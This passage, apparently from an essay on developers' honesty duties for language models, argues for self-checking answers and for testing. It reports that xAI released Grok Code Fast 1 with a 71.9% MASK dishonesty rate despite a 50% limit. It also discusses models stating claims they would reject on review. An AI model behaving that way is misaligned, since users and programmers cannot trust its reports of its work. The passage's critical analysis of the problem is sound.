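Even under this pessimistic assumption, the check prevents 23 errors and loses 10 right answers. That is worthwhile if an error does at least 0.43 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If an error does more than about 1.5 times as much harm, declining all such questions is better still. This calculation leaves out the time and money a check takes.

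The duty is therefore strongest when errors are harmful and the developer has measured that checking helps. A medical assistant that rejects many of its own drug doses on review shouldn't give those doses to patients without a further check. For a casual trivia game, a clear warning may be enough. A developer can also meet the duty by looking facts up or having the model express its doubts, as long as the method deals effectively with the known errors.

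A company may measure a model's dishonesty and still not act on the result. xAI's safety framework set a limit of 50% for dishonesty on MASK. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the company announced Grok Code Fast 1's release a week after publishing the framework, although the model's rate was 71.9%. xAI argued that this was not a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the coding model as a general assistant. The intended use matters, but programmers also rely on a coding model to report truthfully whether its work succeeded.

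If only developers who know about the gap had a duty, they could avoid that duty by not testing. A reasonable standard would also require them to test for the gap before offering a model for uses where false answers can do serious harm. They must also be honest about what they find. There is less doubt that a company can deceive than that a model can, because a company has employees with beliefs and intentions. If a company tells customers that its model checks every answer, while knowing that the model often states claims it would reject, it is misleading them whether or not the model believes anything.
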